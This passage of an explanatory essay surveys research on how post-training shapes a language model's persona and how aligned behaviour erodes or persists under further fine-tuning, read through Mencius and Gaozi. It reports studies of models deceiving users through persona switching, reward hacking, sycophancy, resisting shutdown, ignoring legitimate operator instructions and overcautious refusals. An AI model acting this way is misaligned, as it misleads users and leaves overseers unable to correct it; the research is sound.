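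Post-trained models also contain some features that their base models lack. In one study these made up less than 1% of the total, but they included features for refusing requests, responding to false information and answering questions about the model's own emotions. These are close to what alignment training is for, so a small share of the features might matter a lot for the Assistant's values. Anthropic also cautions that its evidence may overrepresent features inherited from pretraining, because researchers may find them easier to interpret than features the model learns later.

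One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that post-training lets the Assistant's preferences affect what the model predicts outside the Assistant's own speech. The researchers wrote a message from a user who would flip a coin to decide which of two tasks to give the Assistant. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. Although the user was still speaking, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variations of the test, the base model gave each outcome about half the time.

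Anthropic's researchers can explain this in several ways. On what they call the operating system view, the language model is a simulator with no aims of its own, and the Assistant's traits have spread to other parts of the simulation. On the opposite view, the model has acquired aims and only plays the Assistant, which they illustrate with the popular image of a shoggoth, an alien monster wearing a friendly mask. On an intermediate view, the model may have a simple mechanism that selects which character to play.

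Even that simple mechanism could mislead users. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. A company trains it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would mislead the user even though Bob's denial was sincere. Examining each character would not reveal this deception, because it comes from the rule for choosing among them, which post-training built.

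Heavier reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and its successful attempts are reinforced, may increase what post-training adds. Programs trained this way have learned to play chess and Go far better than any person. They started from random numbers and did not copy human games, so nothing in them came from simulated people. Anthropic expects that much larger amounts of such training could make language models less like their base models. *AI 2027* forecasts that training of this kind will come to use more computing power than pretraining. Anthropic did not have the impression that the persona selection model became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only an impression. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter summary, lists two points on which the company is less confident, which are whether the theory will remain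 accurate and whether post-training already gives models goals that belong to no character.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* takes the pessimistic side ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability). It accepts that selecting a persona works well now but calls the theory incomplete for both present and future models. A commenter on the essay explains the mechanism with an example. Suppose a model's reasoning is about as good as the writing of someone with an IQ of 160, with some attempts better than others. The parts that imitate people will be most active in the worse attempts, because pretraining included plenty of text by people with an IQ of 120 and almost none by people with an IQ of 200. Reinforcing the best attempts would then weaken the human-like parts and strengthen newer ones.

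Another participant agrees that new machinery develops but doubts that it brings new goals, since the training still rewards the model for pursuing whatever goal the user has set. This participant worries more that rewarding relentless concentration on a task might select a harmful persona, the relentless paperclip-maker of AI fiction. Neither side offers an experiment, but developers could test the first argument by checking whether tools such as persona vectors predict a model's behaviour less well as reinforcement learning goes on.

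### Neither Mencius nor Gaozi exactly

Selecting a character from a large cast fits neither Mencius's nor Gaozi's account of human nature. Mencius held that people's inborn moral feelings all favour goodness and that bad people have been damaged, like Ox Mountain after its trees were cut down. But a base model can portray a saboteur as fully as a helpful programmer, and the saboteur isn't a damaged version of the programmer. Gaozi compared human nature to willow wood that has to be carved into cups, and to water that flows whichever way a channel is dug. A base model's characters, however, exist before post-training begins. Gaozi comes closer on who decides, because developers choose the Assistant from outside, and training on a few thousand examples of insecure code is enough to shift which character the model plays.

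Mencius comes closest to the idea of selecting a character in 6A15, where he distinguishes the greater and lesser parts of a person. Both are present from the start, as the helpful programmer and the saboteur are in a base model. But the lesser parts are only the senses, which are not malicious, and the heart that should govern them belongs to the same person. A base model has no such heart, at least on the operating system view. After post-training, something favours one character over the others, as the coin experiment shows. If nothing in the base model could do this, post-training built the part that does, even when the favoured character came from the training text.

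## How trained values hold up under further training

An assistant's training often continues after its release. A hospital may fine-tune it on medical notes, or a software company on its own code, without meaning to change its character. If post-training reshaped the assistant's values, as a carver shapes wood into a cup, they should survive further training. If it only held back the old behaviour, as a dam holds water on a hill, further training may let that behaviour return.

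Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found an effect that resembles Mencius's dammed water. They call it elasticity, and it is the same return toward pretraining behaviour that Tice and colleagues looked for in their own models. Ji and colleagues call a model elastic if a simple procedure can return it nearly to its earlier state with far less data than the alignment training used.

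### A language model as a compressor

Their explanation comes from data compression. A program that compresses files gives common patterns short codes and rare patterns long ones, so it needs good estimates of how common each pattern is. A language model supplies these estimates by assigning a probability p to each possible next token, and the ideal code for a token is −log₂ p bits long. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text well is therefore the same as training it to compress text well.

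A dataset's compression rate is its compressed length divided by its original length, so a low rate means that the model predicts the dataset well. Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree of possible texts that branches at every token, and they assume that a model of limited size can learn the tree only down to a certain depth. If the tree has M endings at that depth, log M is the code length the model would need if every ending were equally likely. The normalised compression rate is log M minus the ordinary rate. It measures how much the model improves on blind guessing, which makes different datasets comparable.

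### The formula

In their main theorem, a model learns from three datasets: a large one that stands for pretraining text, a much smaller one that stands for alignment data, and a disturbance, smaller still, that stands for later training. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and l the size of the disturbance divided by the size of the alignment data. If γ_pre and γ_align are the normalised rates of the pretraining and alignment data, then

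dγ_align/dl = Θ(k × dγ_pre/dl), where k is much greater than 1 and l is much less than 1

The symbol Θ means that the two sides stay within a constant factor of each other as k grows. As the disturbance grows, the rate for the alignment data changes about k times as fast as the rate for the pretraining data, so a dataset's rate shifts in inverse proportion to its size.

Suppose a developer used a trillion tokens of pretraining text and a billion tokens of alignment data, so that k is 1,000, and suppose the constant factor is 1. If further training on ten million tokens shifts the pretraining rate by 0.0001 bits per token (an invented figure), the alignment rate shifts by 0.1 bits per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the shifts add up to 0.01 bits for pretraining text and 10 bits for alignment data. If both shifts make the text less likely, the pretraining passage loses less than 1% of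 its probability, while the aligned reply becomes about 1,000 times less likely.

Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. A pull stretches the stiff spring slightly and the soft one much more, but stiffness multiplied by stretch is the same for both. With sizes of 1,000 and 1, for example, stretches of 0.0001 and 0.1 both give a product of 0.1.

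The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the datasets are independent of one another and that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of their theory. In the theorem, the model also learns all three datasets together, whereas a hospital trains the assistant on its notes after the alignment training has finished. The theorem therefore describes how a model of limited size would divide its capacity among datasets, which is only a rough guide to what happens when one kind of training follows another.

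The difference between the two rates also depends on α, a parameter of the Pareto distribution that Ji and colleagues assume to be large. In their proof, the alignment rate changes k/α² times as fast as the pretraining rate, so if α were 5, the factor of 1,000 in the example would shrink to 40. The paper's claim that fine-tuning may damage alignment "by orders of magnitude" more than pretraining therefore depends on a number that Ji and colleagues did not measure.

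The published theorem also differs from the one on Peking University's project page for the paper. In the paper, both rates rise as the disturbance grows, but on the project page the alignment rate rises while the pretraining rate falls. The page's pretraining data already includes text like the alignment data and the disturbance. The page also defines the normalised rate the other way round, as the ordinary rate minus log M, so a rise means worse prediction. The project page's version fits the idea of a return to pretraining better, because the model becomes slightly better at predicting pretraining text and much worse at predicting alignment data. Both versions contain the factor k.

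### A quick fall, then a slow one

Ji and colleagues first tested whether a model is easier to train back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on three datasets and saved three snapshots of each model during training. They then trained earlier snapshots on answers written by later ones, and later snapshots on answers written by earlier ones. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the answers it is learning, was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) and others large (0.2268 against 0.3229). Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so part of the gap may come from differences in the answers rather than resistance to training.

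Ji and colleagues also trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B either to continue film reviews favourably or to answer safely in conversation, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Then they trained the same models on contrary examples. Models that had seen more good examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster at first, then more slowly, and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues explain that a model's score falls quickly while its behaviour is far from its pretraining behaviour and slowly once it is close.

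The models trained on the most good examples ended up worse than the others after the contrary training, which doesn't fit the spring comparison well. A simple pull toward pretraining would bring them all to the same behavior. The contrary examples must have had some effect of their own, and this experiment can't separate that effect from the pull.

The pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards in the larger ones, and a model with 72 billion showed elasticity too. Ji and colleagues repeated the test on snapshots of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the initial fall was steeper in the later snapshots. This is the best support for the formula, since k grows with the amount of pretraining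 data. But a model with more pretraining may learn faster from any examples, including contrary ones.

The effect also appeared when the contrary stage used pairs of better and worse answers. Because of the cost, the researchers have not followed it through a model's full pretraining and alignment.

### The rebound force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a way to separate the effect of the new examples from the pull that comes from the model itself. They define an alignment score S, the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. In the simplest case, where each answer is a single token and training on one answer doesn't affect the others, a small training step changes the score by

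ΔS = η × S(1 − S) × [drive − S × N₊ + (1 − S) × N₋]

Here η is the size of the training step. The drive is positive if the new examples resemble the model's good answers more than its bad ones. The other two terms in the bracket make up the rebound force. N₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the model's good answers, which measures how narrow they are. It is 1 for a model with one stock good answer and 0.1 for a model with ten equally likely ones. N₋ is the same measure for bad answers.

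Dividing a small change in S by S(1 − S) gives the change in log-odds, so the bracket multiplied by η is what the earlier arithmetic of leans and pushes called a push. The difference is that the model's present state now does some of the pushing. These invented cases show how much:

| Model | S | N₊ | N₋ | Rebound force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good, with one stock answer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.89 |
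| Mostly good, with ten varied answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Mostly bad, with one stock answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.89 |

The force works against whichever behaviour dominates. It grows as that behaviour becomes more common and as the answers expressing it become more alike.

This formula has no term for pretraining. If good and bad answers are equally narrow, the rebound force disappears when S is 0.5, whatever the base model did. Pretraining can affect the result only indirectly, through the answers available to the model and, in the full theory, through how training on one answer changes the probability of another. The formula therefore explains why extreme behaviour is unstable better than it explains why a model would stop at its pretraining behaviour.

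Huang and colleagues tested the idea on three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They trained the models toward a behaviour, then in the opposite direction, using 8,192 examples at each stage. The models quickly returned to their starting behaviour, however long the earlier training had lasted.

To study narrowness, Huang and colleagues paired one set of harmful requests with four sets of replies. The first repeated a single refusal sentence, the second used ten such sentences, the third used ordinary varied replies, and the fourth rewrote those varied replies in ten styles, including poetic and witty ones. Llama and Gemma became safer after learning from more varied replies. Models that had learned from narrower replies lost their safe behaviour faster, even among models at the same level of safety. These results agree with the formula, but they aren't measurements of the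 forces themselves, which are too complex to calculate in models of this size. The theory also covers only training on sample answers with limited data, and it may not hold at industrial scale.

### What a reversed model keeps

A model can return to its old behaviour and still carry traces of the training that was reversed. Huang and colleagues found the points during the reverse training where each model's score matched that of its starting point, then measured the probability the model gave to examples from the earlier stage. For Gemma, the average log-probability per token of the safe replies was −1.376 at the start, −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and a full reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and a reversal. Numbers closer to zero mean higher probabilities, so the model still gave safe replies a higher probability than it had at first, and the increase was larger after longer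 training.

When Huang and colleagues retrained the reversed models on the original examples, those first trained for longer relearned the behaviour faster. They call this the rehearsal priming effect and found it for safe replies and for both favourable and unfavourable film reviews.

Emergent misalignment also left traces after further training. Training on harmless advice quickly corrected models that had become broadly misaligned, but the misalignment came back unusually fast when they were exposed to bad examples again. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on behaviour alone to check whether a model has recovered. A tendency to revert to the pretrained state can't by itself explain these traces, since a complete return to that state would have removed them.

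### When the new training is harmless

Training on contrary examples is a severe test, and most companies that fine-tune a model aren't trying to make it worse. In the narrowness experiment, ordinary instruction data unrelated to safety also eroded the models' safe behaviour, and did so faster after narrow training. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, saw no return toward pretraining levels after training their models further on multiple-choice questions and programming exercises.

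Minder and colleagues found a difference between values and refusals. After post-training, they trained their models on 60,000 samples of educational text about chemistry. Every model then scored lower on keeping to the written values and on choices about AI risks, but the models trained on reflections on those values from the start of pretraining still scored highest.

Refusals were less durable. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training in values gave no clear protection. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training into the chemistry text, the share stayed at about 2%, and the models also recovered their performance on the value tests.

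These results only partly agree with those of Tice and colleagues, who used different models and text and tested choices between two written actions, not refusals. Both studies found that some of the advantage from pretraining survives harmless further training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity for a similar view, that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour but not behaviour learned in pretraining.

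### Is it equally easy to go either way?

Elasticity makes good models worse when someone trains them to be bad, but it also makes bad models better. Ji and colleagues ran their film-review experiment in reverse, with unfavourable reviews first and favourable ones afterwards, and saw the same kind of return, again more strongly in larger models. Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of training on harmless advice sharply reduced emergent misalignment.

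Neither study shows that the two directions are equally easy. Huang and colleagues used smaller training steps for misalignment than for safety in two of their three models, and they measured misalignment with 44 questions but safety with 1,000 requests. A fair comparison would start two copies of a model equally far from their shared base, one better and one worse, and then measure how much of the same training each needs to return to it.

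The answer may also depend on the trait. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, started with 108 models that had already learned some kind of misbehaviour. They applied seven methods of consistency training, which encourages a model to give similar outputs to related inputs without anyone marking the answers as good or bad. This generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), but it increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Africa and Mani suspect the cause is how these methods generate their own training examples, so the result doesn't show that the models were inclined to flatter to begin with. Still, it means a developer can't count on further training to remove a bad trait.

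### What makes good behaviour last

Broad training in good character may help more than a list of refusals. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model invent realistic situations that test fifteen traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields that include medicine, law and engineering. They used these situations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and left the rest unchanged. On 44 of 53 other tests of good behaviour, this model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. When they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on the ten tests they checked, so the gain came from what they rewarded.

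They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and compared it with a version from before the reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Test | Fall without trait training | Fall with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Medical answers for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
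| Following OpenAI's written rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the model with trait training. Tice and colleagues found no consistent protection of this kind from pretraining alone. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out a serious flaw in the comparison between the two models: the model without trait training had missed the whole stage of reinforcement learning, not just the 5% devoted to good character. Any large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change.

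A test using instructions was better controlled, since both models had received the same amount of reinforcement learning. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told each model to behave like a careless medical adviser, the average score on five health tests fell by 0.251 for the ordinary model and 0.119 for the one with trait training. When they told the models to be careful advisers instead, the scores rose by almost the same amount, 0.088 and 0.093 respectively. Trait training had made the model more resistant to harmful instructions without making it less responsive to good ones. This is the kind of unequal resistance Mencius claimed for human nature, except that engineers had put it there. The model with trait training also refused slightly more ordinary requests, 2.7% against 1.5%.

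Teaching reasons may help as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that some of the benefits Kutasov and colleagues got from it lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes small-scale tests of the same idea with three behaviours: putting final answers in a box, showing concern for animals and resisting shutdown. Training on the reason for a behaviour carried it into new situations better than training on examples alone. This is evidence about how far a behaviour spreads, but one that spreads widely can still be easy to reverse.

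Values may also last longer when a model represents them similarly. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports that when the values in a set correspond to similar directions in a model's internal activity, models trained on that set tend to better resist attempts to make them misbehave. Developers could use this correlation to compare sets of values before training, but it doesn't show that making values more alike would make a model more resistant.

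The later training matters as much as the earlier training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which covers GPT-4o and twelve open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, finds that developers can often stop narrow fine-tuning after a model has learned the task but before it becomes misaligned. In the remaining cases, stopping once the model had made 75% to 87% of its progress on the task still kept it aligned. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to single training examples and finds that those most at odds with the aligned model's predictions contribute most to the reversion.

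Behaviour that lasts through further training isn't always good. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes alignment as "selectively sticky". Some decisions stayed the same even when a legitimate operator, such as a business using the model, gave contrary instructions, and fine-tuning sometimes made this resistance worse. A hospital could be unable to adjust an assistant's overcautious habits, and the same assistant could also lose its safety training.

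### How the images compare with the evidence

The carved cup fits these experiments worst, because a cup doesn't turn back into a tree, whereas short training reversed most of the fine-tuned behaviours, good and bad. The image suits broad reinforcement learning better, if the results of Jagadeesh and colleagues hold up against a fairer comparison. It also suits the decisions that operators couldn't change. Even in these cases, nobody has tested whether the behaviour would survive years of further training.

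The image of dammed water fits better. It explains why trained behaviour is lost quickly at first and then more slowly, and why safe behaviour can be lost during training that had nothing to do with safety, since water runs downhill without being pushed. But the low ground here is pretraining behaviour, which may be good or bad. Models that learned to give bad advice and then went back to normal were also running downhill, and a model that had read about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining would have its low ground somewhere better. Mencius assumed that water always runs toward the good because he took human nature to be the same in everyone, whereas a developer can choose where a model's low ground is. The image also can't explain the traces that Huang and colleagues found, since water that has run back to the pond is no easier to lift the next time.

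Gaozi's comparison of human nature to water, which flows wherever someone digs a channel, explains those traces well. Reopening a filled-in ditch is easier than digging a new one, whether it leads to good or to bad. The comparison also fits the finding that both good and bad behaviours were reversible, since his water flows as readily one way as the other. It fits less well with the finding that ordinary instruction data was enough to weaken safe behaviour, because water should stay in its channel until someone digs another.

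Mencius's image of the sprout fits the ways developers can preserve trained values. Minder and colleagues kept their models safe by mixing a few thousand of the old examples into the new text, which is more like a farmer's regular weeding than a carver's finished work. The effects of varied training also lasted longer than those of one stock refusal repeated thousands of times, as Mencius might expect of a virtue that has grown rather than a memorised rule. The image fails on one important point, because Mencius names no inborn sprout of cruelty, yet bad behaviour also left traces in models and returned when they saw bad examples again.
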